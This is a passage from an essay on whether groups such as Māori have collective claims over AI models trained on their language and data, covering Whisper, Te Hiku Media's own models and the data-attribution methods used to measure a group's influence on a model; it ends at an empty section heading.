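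The novices in this case are in Ben's position, and they benefited. The best workers may have lost some of what made them valuable, though the productivity figures don't show what happened to their pay or jobs. Viljoen would ask whether the company uses the pooled skill to exploit its workers, for instance by replacing the people who taught the assistant or weakening their bargaining position. Ekelhart and colleagues share these collective concerns, but they also reject any simple claim of individual ownership, because workers develop their judgement with the help of colleagues, clients and an employer who pays for the infrastructure. This is a reason to give support workers a say in how the company uses the assistant and shares the gains, but not to give them ownership of it.

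### Keeping general knowledge free

Critics can object that general knowledge belongs to everyone. A linguist may describe a dialect without asking its speakers, and a historian may write about a people who object. Learning a language does not use it up. If a shared stake in a pattern gave a group control over it, dictionaries and news reports would need permission too, and leaders could suppress findings they disliked. The Havasupai case illustrates this worry, because how people first reached North America interests everyone.

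Supporters of collective claims can reply that they want to control uses, not knowledge. Police officers have long known what certain tattoos mean, and Viljoen's complaint is about what happens to Ben. The Havasupai could likewise object to research on their blood without claiming that nobody may study migration from other evidence. This is a good reply, but it limits groups that want to keep a model from learning their language at all to objecting to how people collect the data and use the model, not to the learning itself.

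They can also reply that a company's model is not free knowledge. The linguist publishes her findings, while a developer may keep the weights secret and charge the speakers for access. Anyone who thinks that general knowledge should stay free has some reason to want those speakers to get access to the model on favorable terms. This argument supports a claim to benefit but not a claim to control, and it is much weaker when the developer lets anyone download the weights.

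A third reply is that a trainee who learns from experienced nurses competes for one job, while software that learns from them can compete for thousands at once. Competition on that scale may justify rules that nobody would impose on trainees, such as a requirement to consult staff before introducing the software, but it doesn't turn nursing knowledge into property.

### Science and population inference

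Science depends on drawing conclusions about people who took no part in a study, and Dalenius's goal for databases would rule that out. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) gives the example of a gene linked to a visible trait. Once researchers establish the link, anyone who sees the trait in a stranger can infer something about that person's genome.

Viljoen would not ban such inference, as the example of Waterorg shows. Withdrawing from research may also harm a group. The Navajo Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002, for reasons unrelated to the Havasupai case. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) warns that the largest Indigenous group in the United States is therefore absent from genomic research, and that Indigenous people may miss out on its benefits. That possible loss is for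 the Navajo to weigh, and it doesn't show that they decided wrongly.

Mühlhoff's idea of a "prediction gap" helps distinguish science from scoring. A statistical finding describes a population, and anyone who applies it to a single smoker, such as Dwork's Mary, is making an uncertain prediction about one person. Researchers can publish the finding, while the law restricts such predictions. A doctor who screens Mary for cancer also makes one, but Mary knows and agrees, so the doctor does not violate her predictive privacy. An insurer who secretly uses the finding to raise her premium does violate it. The distinction works well for scoring, but it offers little to the nurses, because the software that writes their notes makes no prediction about any of them.

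### A voice but not a veto

If Adam can't consent for Ben, Ben can't refuse for everyone else either. Some of his neighbours may be afraid of the gang and want the police to have the software. The best support workers may want to withhold their conversations from the assistant, while novices want its help. When people have conflicting stakes in the same pattern, they can't all have a veto, and giving one side a veto would repeat the unfairness that Viljoen objects to. A shared stake is a reason for people to be heard and for their interests to count in the decision.

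Fullerton and Lee suggest that, for stored DNA, representatives of the participants could sit as voting members on the committee that reviews requests to use the samples, and that the committee could publish the requests it grants and refuses. They expect some refusals to look like restrictions on academic freedom. A similar committee could review new uses of a model trained on hospital notes. Its members would need to hear about a proposal before the developer had committed to it, and they would need the power to impose conditions, because otherwise the developer could ignore their objections.

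An institution that represents everyone affected can also refuse a use of data after weighing their interests. Viljoen thinks her account rules out using face images to build recognition products for police, as the company Clearview AI did, because such products create unequal relations.

Small groups have reason to distrust this arrangement. In a national institution, a few thousand speakers of a minority language could explain their objections and then lose the vote to a majority that wants a cheap translation service. Viljoen acknowledges that democratic governance has to balance fair recognition with special concern for some minorities, but she doesn't say how. Peter-Lucas Jones says that it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri speaks their language. A stake that Māori share with everyone else affected can't give them that authority.

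## Arguing from self-determination

When Jones says that Māori should decide whether Siri speaks their language, he is relying on who Māori are, whatever a model's effects on them may be. Māori are a people, and the argument from self-determination gives a people authority over its own knowledge:

1. A people has a right to govern its own affairs.
2. Its language and knowledge are among those affairs.
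3. A company that builds a model of the language for others to use is making a decision about the language.
4. The company therefore needs the people's permission.

This argument can hold even if nobody is harmed or identifiable. A foreign survey team that crosses a border without permission wrongs the country even if it damages nothing and no citizen ever sees it. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist whom Context interviewed, says, "Data is like our land and natural resources". The third step is the hardest to defend, because a model takes nothing away from a language, and the developer may have used recordings that speakers put online themselves.

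### Four statements of the right

Indigenous data sovereignty is the position that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, their lands and their knowledge. Four texts set out most of this position.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property over these. Article 13 gives them the right to revitalise, use, develop and transmit their languages, but does not use the word "control". The declaration therefore gives a people firmer support for restricting a model's use of its recorded stories than for restricting what the model learns of its grammar. The declaration is not a binding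 treaty. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, although all four later endorsed it.

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) starting in 1998, while taking over health surveys of their own communities. Ownership means a community owns its information collectively, the way a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage of research, and access means a community can see data about itself wherever it is held. Possession is physical control of the data, which makes the other three principles enforceable.

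The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 in response to the open data movement, whose principles are about making data easy to find and reuse. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, published six principles in 2018, which the Open University reproduces. The network defines Māori data to include information about Māori language and environments, so measurements of a river's water count even though they describe no person. Under *rangatiratanga* (authority), Māori have an inherent right to control the creation, analysis, use and reuse of Māori data, and should store it in New Zealand whenever possible. Under *whanaungatanga* (obligations), collective rights prevail over individual rights in some contexts, so a speaker's consent may not be enough to share a recording.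 Under *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), Māori decide which data to restrict and which to open.

| Text | What it covers | Nearest it comes to a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| UN declaration, Article 31 | Heritage, knowledge and cultural expressions | Intellectual property over them |
| OCAP | Information about First Nations | Control of every stage of research |
| CARE | Indigenous data | A fair share of any value created from the data |
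| Te Mana Raraunga | Data from or about Māori, including the language | Control over analysis, use and reuse |

None of the four mentions trained models. Training on a people's recordings is a use of them, so a developer needs permission under at least the last three. It is less clear that the finished weights are themselves the people's data, which matters if the developer has already trained the model. CARE's principle on benefit applies most readily to models, since a model is a kind of value created from data. To claim control over the model, a community has to argue that its authority over data extends to whatever a developer makes from it. More recent proposals make this argument explicitly. *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (Park, 2026) calls for Indigenous peoples to have meaningful authority over how developers build and use AI systems that involve their languages and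 knowledge.

### What Whisper learned of Māori

OpenAI released Whisper on 21 September 2022, making the weights public but keeping the training data private. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* lists all 1,381 hours of Māori as translation data, meaning Māori speech paired with English text, and none as transcription data, which would pair it with Māori text.

OpenAI used software to identify the language of each recording, and most of the translation data it labelled as Welsh was actually English speech. Outsiders can't check whether the same thing happened with Māori, so the true amount of Māori may be smaller than the 1,381 hours the software labelled.

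The best of several versions made 38.5 errors per hundred words of Māori, and the smallest made 94.5. In translation from Māori into English, the best version scored 10.2 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, compared with 34.6 for German.

Even the 38.5 is hard to interpret, because the test, FLEURS, is poor. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed it as they would assess a student of Māori. They found only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language badly, reading sentences translated from English Wikipedia. One translator described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. Duncan and colleagues work at Te Hiku Media, which built its own test from 37 speakers, four of them native speakers born before 1930. As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing those four, its score on FLEURS got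 worse.

### What the Papa Reo team objected to

Papa Reo is Te Hiku Media's language technology project. According to RNZ, Te Hiku belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) of the Far North, and the New Zealand government is funding Papa Reo for seven years from 2020. The team published its objections in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023).

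The first objection was about where the data came from. The software developer Willison (2023) picked out the main questions: where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make "a derived work" and release it. The phrase comes from copyright law, which doesn't cover a learned grammar, so the legal claim is weak for most of what Whisper learned about Māori. Who gave OpenAI that right still makes sense as a moral question, and the third step of the argument depends on it.

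The team also objected to the free release, according to the extracts in The Open University's case study. Mahelona and colleagues argued that open models create more opportunities for outside companies than for minority communities, and that an authoritarian government could adapt one to spy on an Indigenous group. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, so the loss of control is permanent.

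Their last objection was that only Māori should sell Māori language as a service, especially since non-Māori had once tried to make the language extinct.

Te Hiku then fine-tuned Whisper to see how good it could become, continuing the model's training on a smaller set of recordings that Te Hiku looks after for its community. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the team's post, reports that the error rate fell significantly, and that the new transcripts had punctuation and followed the speech more closely. Te Hiku still refused to use the model in production, on ethical grounds. If the team had objected only to Whisper's bad Māori, this improvement would have largely satisfied it. Te Hiku had a rival product, which could make a sceptic doubt its motives, but it is a charity, and refusing a better starting point made its own work harder.

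### Te Hiku's own model

Te Hiku trained its first speech recognition model on nearly 400 hours of recordings from a campaign in which members of the public contributed their voices. Leoni, Steven and colleagues report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (2024) that the training data later grew to about 5,000 hours and the error rate on Te Hiku's own test fell from 27% to 10%. The model has 120 million weights, compared with 1.55 billion for the largest Whisper models. Te Hiku keeps its test private to protect the community's sovereignty, so outsiders can't check the 10% figure or run other models on the same recordings.

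Leoni and colleagues also describe a new version that Te Hiku held back even though its error rate had fallen. In the Far North, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had always used the standard spelling, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which means nothing. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to link the sound too firmly to the letter h. It added about 90 hours of varied regional speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic bilingual speech, and released the model only once its language specialists were satisfied.

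A general developer might reasonably have shipped the earlier version, since it would have given the average user better transcripts. Te Hiku answers to the five iwi and treated recognition of their dialect as a requirement that no gain elsewhere could outweigh. Unlike payment or consultation alone, authority over the model let the people who speak the dialect decide which errors were acceptable.

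### The request to retrain without Māori

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user mmitchell asked for someone to work with Māori to settle how their data could be used, and for a new version of Whisper trained without Māori-language data.

Sanchit Gandhi of Hugging Face replied that only OpenAI had the dataset, so only OpenAI could retrain the model. As a workaround, he suggested setting the probability of the Māori label to zero. Whisper predicts a recording's language before transcribing it in that language, so with this setting it never predicts Māori. The weights stay unchanged, and anyone who downloads the model can skip the setting. A Māori recording would still produce a transcript, but labeled as another language.

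Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku said in the discussion that his side wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, but did not want the data itself. Gandhi could explain the origins of FLEURS, which has a published paper, but not those of Whisper's training data. The request to retrain went no further in that discussion, and the version of Whisper that OpenAI released in November 2023 still supports Māori. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

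A people could more plausibly refuse to let a model work in its language than veto the whole model. Māori supplied about 0.2% of Whisper's audio, and the model covers dozens of other languages. If every people could veto a whole model, nobody could build one. However, a developer can reliably prevent a model from working in a particular language only before training.

### A voice for three iwi

At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng have built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They recorded a local authority on the language reading thousands of sentences, and Google funded the work with an unrestricted gift (University of Waikato, *A voice for the future*, 2025). Keegan was grateful but thought Māori should build such tools themselves, because a large international company won't save some 8,000 languages.

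Many AI tools already produce Māori. ChatGPT writes it fluently in the standard form that schools and television use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026). Keegan calls such output "colonised" because it gives one answer where Māori accept several. For example, iwi differ over whether the star Puanga or the star cluster Matariki marks the new year.

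Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a copy of the IEEE Spectrum article, reports that the voice needed under eight hours of good recordings, where developers usually recommend hundreds. The word error rate was 6.78%. Testers usually calculate this rate for a synthetic voice by having software transcribe the speech and comparing the result with the original text, so it measures clarity and not whether the dialect is right. A professional evaluator and 68 fluent speakers also listened to the voice. The software runs on a local machine, so people can use the voice without sending anything to a company abroad.

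In 1News' *What is real?* (2025), Keegan said that in law the speaker gives up the right to her voice, but that "ownership isn't the right question". He asked instead who the voice's guardian is. Because it is the voice of a community, he planned to agree with the iwi Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa on how to protect it, less for the speaker than for her children and later generations. They had not finished those talks in September 2025. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* reported that the voice was still in testing in February 2026.

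The speaker agreed to the recordings, so no individual's rights are at issue, but the iwi would still have a say. The plan also gives authority to the iwi, the level at which the dialect exists. Keegan offers the method as a template for other iwi, who could set their own terms. Such an arrangement is much easier with a new voice than with a model like Whisper, because the people who built the voice wanted guardians from the start.

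### Whether a language belongs to anyone

Critics object that nobody owns a language, since learning it doesn't use it up. When the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre asked Wikipedia to remove its article on palawa kani, a language the centre has rebuilt from historical records, the Wikimedia Foundation refused because copyright can't stop people from writing about a whole language. The refusal was surely right as law, and it also seems right as policy, since a power to remove the article would also cover dictionaries.

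Exclusive ownership would also undermine the language's revival. New Zealand's government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040, and many of them will not be Māori. If only Māori may sell Māori language as a service, it is hard to see why a non-Māori teacher should be allowed to charge for evening classes. Mahelona and colleagues' position on commerce needs a limit, such as applying only to automated services, and that limit doesn't follow from the history of suppression alone.

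Many Māori who make these claims don't rely on ownership. Amber Craig sees data as something to steward, which fits Keegan's question about guardians. Shedlock, interviewed by The Spinoff, believes that learning is open to all, but that knowledge changes its meaning when nobody in the community vouches for it. When Air New Zealand tried to trademark a logo containing the greeting "kia ora" in 2019, Māori leaders were angry that a company wanted to own part of the language, an objection that people who think nobody owns a language should share.

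New Zealand law gives guardianship some support. In the Māori text of the 1840 treaty with the British Crown, Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Crown promised chiefs authority over their *taonga* (treasures). In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the treaty, found that the Māori language is a taonga and that the Crown has to protect it. *Māori Rights Must Shape AI Future, Says Dayle Takitimu* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Takitimu, an advocate, wants the treaty to shape AI rules too. But the treaty binds the Crown, not OpenAI, so Māori would need the government to act on it.

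A critic can argue that guardianship amounts to ownership if it includes the power to exclude people. This is partly fair, since a guardian who can forbid any model from learning a language has much the same power as an owner. Guardianship is easier to defend when it covers particular things, such as an archive, a synthetic voice or a service that presents itself as speaking Māori, and when the guardian must use its power for the language's benefit. On that view, Māori have a strong claim to refuse the use of Te Hiku's archive and a reasonable claim to set standards for commercial Māori speech products. Their claim to stop a company from training a model to learn the language from public sources is much weaker, though the company should still disclose its sources.

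### States and other language communities

Governments often use the term "data sovereignty" differently. Since 2015, for example, Russia has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in Russia. Such rules give the state power over records, including the power to inspect them, but don't affect what a model has learned. Te Mana Raraunga also wants data stored in its home country, but so that the people it describes can govern it.

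In international law all peoples have the right of self-determination, so a nation with a state could use the same argument. It works best for a country like Iceland, where nearly everyone speaks a language that few people speak elsewhere. Iceland's government chose to cooperate, announcing in 2023 that it was working with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. The argument works badly for French, which is used in public life in dozens of countries. France can't give permission on behalf of Senegal or Quebec, and if each had a veto, the strictest would decide for all.

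Some of the argument's force also comes from history. Te Hiku asks for control partly because a colonial state tried to replace Māori with English. France has no such history with French, and French governments long tried to suppress Breton and Occitan. A state also needs the argument less, because its parliament can regulate any company that sells there. Michael Running Wolf, the founder of Indigenous in AI, told Context that a US tribe can restrict data collection only within its own borders, and that companies have no legal duty to compensate communities or give them access to the data.

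The argument from self-determination is harder to make for Deaf signers. Many regard themselves as a community with its own language and culture, but they have no territory or treaty. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that the official board for the language wants Deaf people, including Deaf Māori, more involved in developing new technology. The board's chair, Catherine Greenwood, fears errors in hospitals and courts, and asks whether AI tools teach the right signs. Deaf people don't need the status of a people to raise these concerns, because their safety, jobs and expertise are good enough reasons to involve them. They would need a stronger argument only if they also wanted to refuse accurate tools.

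### Whether withholding data harms the language

A language that people can't use on their phones may lose its young speakers, especially if voice replaces keyboards, as Keegan expects. Many more people will use large companies' products than will ever use Te Hiku's, and if the best archives stay closed, those companies will train on whatever remains, including the kind of clumsy translated Māori that Duncan and colleagues found in FLEURS.

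Te Hiku replies that it withholds recordings from particular companies, not from technology. Its own model and the Waikato voice show that a community can build good tools with far less data than large developers use. But Te Hiku had a radio archive going back to 1990, public money and a staff of specialists. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that by 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours and still found transcription by hand slow and expensive. Most small languages have no comparable resources, so refusing could leave them without speech technology for a long time.

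Craig fears the opposite outcome, according to Hill: companies would take the data abroad, profit from it and then sell Māori their own knowledge back. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, warns that digitising Indigenous material without community control can give nothing back to the community. Both concerns are reasonable, but nobody can yet weigh them precisely because there is little evidence on how much speech technology helps to create new speakers.

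Communities can share some data without giving up all control over it. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, worked with Google to improve how its maps pronounce Māori place names. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project in which Google does not own the recordings, an Indigenous committee advises on them, and the researchers are looking for rules that would let Indigenous people decide on future uses. This arrangement gives people power over the recordings, which they could use to negotiate over a model before anyone trains it.

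If a people has the right to decide, it doesn't lose that right by deciding badly. The risk to the language is a reason for Māori to think hard before refusing and for others to argue with them. It would justify overriding them only if outsiders were better placed to judge what the language needs, and outsiders have a very poor record of deciding that for Māori. Still, the children who may lose the language have no say, so those who refuse on their behalf should reconsider as the technology changes.

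## Measuring how far a group's data shaped a model

A group has to show that its data improved a model if it wants payment for that contribution, but not if it claims authority over its language. The developer may reply to a demand for payment that the data made no difference. Researchers can test this, but the inexpensive tests prove little and the best one is usually too expensive to run.

The best test compares two training runs. Let D be the whole training corpus, S the group's data within it, and f a score for some behaviour, such as the percentage of questions in Meitei that a model answers correctly. Write f(D) for the score of a model trained on D. The removal effect of S is

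Δ(S) = f(D) − f(D without S)

A positive Δ(S) means the group's data raised the score. The result depends on f, since the same text could teach a model to write fluent Meitei without adding to its knowledge of Manipur's history. A claimant therefore has to name the behaviour before anyone can measure the contribution. Five methods give some evidence about Δ(S), and the table lists them from the cheapest to the most convincing.

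| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The corpus and a rule for recognising the group's text | A number of documents, words or hours |
| Probing for memorised phrases | The model and the openings of the group's texts | The share of texts that the model continues word for word |
| Continued pretraining | The model's weights and the group's text | The gain in f after extra training |
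| Attribution scores | The weights, the corpus and a smooth version of f | An estimated effect for each document |
| Full ablation | The corpus and enough computing power to train again | Δ(S) itself, give or take noise |

### Counting and probing

Anyone who holds the corpus can count the group's text. OpenAI's figure for Whisper's Māori audio is such a count, though mislabelled recordings may have inflated it. Even an accurate count is an unreliable guide to influence. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) examined two datasets with many contributors. In one, automatic rules labelled medical text, and a rule's estimated influence grew with the number of examples it labelled. In the other, paid workers wrote sentences for a test of reasoning, and a worker's influence was unrelated to how many they wrote.

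Counting also misses text that teaches a pattern without containing it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English Wikipedia and estimated which 60,000 sentences had most influenced the models' learning of each of 15 points of grammar. One of these points is the rule that allows "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" but not "noticed herself". Sentences containing the relevant construction made up at most 34% of the 60,000 for any point, and less than 19% for 14 of the 15. Most of the rest was indirect evidence, such as simpler sentences with part of the same structure. A model's command of a language may likewise depend on a good deal of text that nobody would count as the group's.

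Probing a model for memorised phrases can show that a text or a copy of it was in the training data. But the copy may have come from outside the group's own data, for example from a foreign travel guide that quotes one of the group's proverbs. A match also doesn't show that the model learned the group's grammar or style from that passage.

### Training the model further

In continued pretraining, a researcher takes a finished model, trains it further on the group's text and measures how much f improves. This requires the weights but not the original corpus, so a university could do it with any model it can download.

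However, the result measures what the text would add now. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish a document's past contribution from its future value, and point out that data which helped to form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it. A small gain could therefore mean that the model learned the group's language thoroughly from the group's own text or from someone else's. A large gain suggests that the original corpus had too little of this material. The improvement Te Hiku Media got from fine-tuning Whisper is good evidence of what its archive could add, and useful in negotiating a licence, but it doesn't show how much Whisper had learned from the Māori audio that OpenAI had already collected.

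Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, check their attribution method by taking the training passages it ranks highest for a sentence, running a single training step on them, and measuring how much the sentence's probability changes. For factual sentences from a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the top passage alone changed the probability by 134% and the top 20 together by 77%. For sentences from a model trained on old books, where style mattered more, the figures were 98% and 471%. They take this as a sign that influence on style is spread over many passages, which fits the idea that a style comes from a group's writing as a whole. However, the book collection had only 2 million tokens, and even random passages changed the probability by more than 40%.

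### Scoring each document

Attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a document without training again. The best known, influence functions, come from the statistics of the 1970s. They calculate how the finished weights would shift if one document counted for slightly less, and then what that shift would do to f. In the form that Dai and colleagues use, with the sign reversed to match Δ(S), the effect of document i is

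Δ(i) ≈ −(1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

- N is the number of documents in the corpus. Each document counts for 1/N of the training.
- gᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on document i, a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the error on that document would rise if the weight increased.
- q is the same kind of list for f. The small ᵀ means that one multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.
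- H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average error over the whole corpus curves around the finished weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns gᵢ into a shift in the weights. The shift is large in directions where the rest of the corpus offers little resistance and small where it offers a lot.
- The minus sign is there because training lowers the error on document i, and so moves the weights against gᵢ.

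If moving the weights against gᵢ also raises f, then Δ(i) is positive and the document helped.

Researchers need two shortcuts in practice. A percentage of correct answers changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth measure, such as the gap between the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong sentence. H is also far too big to compute. Dai and colleagues trained models with 67 million weights, for which H would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so they used a standard approximation called EK-FAC. The formula is accurate only for small changes to models whose error has a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a measure of how sensitive the model is to a sentence, not as a forecast of what retraining would show.

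Influence scores can reflect similar wording instead of similar meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this tends to happen when researchers trace a single test sentence. That would be a serious flaw in a claim about how a country's newspapers frame a story, because the same frame can recur in quite different words. The paper proposes tracing a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as flattering the user. When the researchers removed the top-scoring examples from small fine-tuning datasets and trained again, this method worked better than ordinary influence functions. A cruder version was often about as good as the ordinary method and took 57 seconds per thousand examples instead of 1,161. Before applying either version to a national press, someone would have to define the frame well enough to find it inside the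 model, and the two sides might well disagree about the definition.

Repetition is a worse problem for groups. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught models invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each answer came from. When each fact appeared in only one document, a method called TRAK picked out the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered fewer than 10% of them, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Plain word matching did well throughout because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents. Yu and colleagues improved the gradient methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, mainly by changing how they calculate the gradients and by scoring a document on its few most relevant words. These changes may help trace facts, but a group's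 claim usually concerns things that thousands of documents repeat, and some of these, such as grammar, have no distinctive names to match.

Different methods also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models, and shared words. Methods within a family often agreed, but agreement between families was low. One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. When the two methods came from different families, the predictions were rarely right more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study used only fine-tuned models with at most 8 billion weights, so the figures may differ for pretraining.

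They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over payment, both the group and the developer would have an incentive to do this. A court should therefore make both sides agree on the method before anyone sees the scores, and should want methods from at least two families to support the same conclusion.

### Why single scores don't add up to a group's effect

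Researchers usually score a whole group by adding up the scores of its documents. But when the documents resemble one another, each looks dispensable, as each brain recording did among 50,000, so the sum can leave out most of the group's effect.

Koh and colleagues tested the sum on simple classifiers. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each with between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and retrained the classifier without each one. The summed scores put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, but they mostly understated the size of the effect, sometimes by a lot. That would be good enough to tell which of two groups mattered more, but not to work out a payment. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the order was wrong too.

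Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, published in May, add the part that the sum leaves out. Let f be minus the model's error on a test set, so that a higher f is still better. Their estimate is then

Δ(S) ≈ Σᵢ Δ(i) + (1/2N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ K uⱼ

The first term is the ordinary sum over the group's documents. In the second, uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ is the shift in the model attributed to document i, and K describes how the test error curves around the finished weights. The double sum runs over every pair of documents in the group. A pair usually adds to the group's effect if its documents shift the model in similar directions, and subtracts from it if they shift the model in opposite directions.

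Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has 100 similar documents, that each has a score of 0.01, and that each of the 100 × 100 pairs contributes 0.0005. The single scores add up to 1 and the pairs to 5, so the group's effect is 6, and the sum of single scores is only a sixth of it. With 200 documents, the single scores add up to 2 and the pairs to 20. The more alike a group's members write, the more a sum of single scores underestimates their combined effect. The same sum overestimates what a new batch of similar documents would add to a model, because the second near-duplicate adds much less than the first.

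Heo and colleagues compared their estimate with real retraining for six combinations of data and model, using groups of similar examples. In all six, it tracked the true effects better than the ordinary sum, which hardly tracked them at all on the harder combinations. So the good rankings that Koh and colleagues found don't hold for every kind of model and group. The new estimate is still unproven for foundation models, since the largest model in the removal tests was a small image classifier. Heo and colleagues also used a language model with 8 billion weights, but only to choose which examples to add.

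Matlin and colleagues discuss an example that shows how poorly document scores can work as a guide for removing training data. To make a small language model less toxic, researchers dropped the training documents with the highest scores for toxicity. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Targeting particular words in context worked several times better, because many of the high-scoring documents were mostly harmless.

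### Training without the group's text

In a full ablation, the developer removes S from the corpus, trains again from the start and compares the two models. Training on less text of any kind tends to make a model slightly worse, so the comparison needs a third model, trained without a random sample of the same size. Here is how the results might look for a test in the group's language, with invented numbers:

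| Training corpus | Accuracy (invented) | Loss compared with the full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | – |
| Everything except the group's text | 52 | 8 |
| Everything except a random sample of equal size | 59 | 1 |

The removal effect Δ(S) is 60 − 52 = 8 points. Removing a random sample of ordinary text of the same length lowers the score by 1 point, so 8 − 1 = 7 points are specific to the group's text. If removing the random sample had lowered the score by 7 points, the group's text would have contributed hardly more to the score on this test than any other text of the same length.

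The control sample has to match the group's text in everything except the feature under test. For each influential sentence they removed, Dai and colleagues removed a random sentence of the same length, with similarly common words, from the control model's corpus. Each new model began with the same initial weights as the model they compared it with, and read the remaining sentences in the same order. Removing the influential sentences hurt performance more than removing the controls for all 15 points of grammar, in all five of their starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also hurt performance more than removing sentences picked by word matching, which is a further reason not to rely on shared vocabulary.

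In the invented example, the model knows more of the language than the 7 points reflect. If the test offers four answers to each question, guessing would score 25, so the model without the group's text, which scored 52, still learned a good deal from other sources. The group can claim credit for raising the score from 52, but not for the whole 60.

### Noise and the order of training

Two models trained on the same corpus differ because training starts from random weights and the data is usually shuffled. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. With that much noise, a gap of 7 points is fairly good evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 3 is not. Averaging five runs of each model reduces the standard deviation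 of the gap to about 1.3 points.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on many random subsets of the data and compared the variance due to chance with the variance due to the choice of subset. The ratio of the first to the second, λ, was 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for another small language model, but 3.43 for an image classifier.

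Noise can also make a good attribution method look bad. Researchers check a method by correlating its predictions with the results of real retraining. If the true correlation is ρ and they average R runs per subset, they will typically observe

ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

At λ = 3.43, a true correlation of 0.5 is measured as 0.24 with one run per subset and 0.39 with five. A developer could cite the lower figure as proof that attribution doesn't work, even though the check itself causes much of the weakness. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This matches the accuracy of the usual five-run check with a half to a fifth as many training runs.

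The order of the data also matters, because text used late in training influences a model more than text used early. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that researchers often confuse two questions: how much a body of text would matter if someone shuffled the corpus and trained again, and how much it influenced a particular model, given that model's actual training history. A group that wants a share of an existing product's revenue needs an answer to the second question. The first is more useful for setting a standard licence fee that covers future models.

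Measurements taken at different stages of training can seem to contradict each other. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) divided a training run into four stages and measured the effect of removing various 1% portions of the data at each one.

The data's typical effect on the model's error fell by a factor of 44 between the first stage and the last, but the error itself fell by a factor of about 600. As a share of the error, the effect therefore grew from 0.08% to about 1.1%. Both results are true, so a developer could cite the absolute decrease and a claimant the relative increase.

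### Neighbouring languages and outside authors

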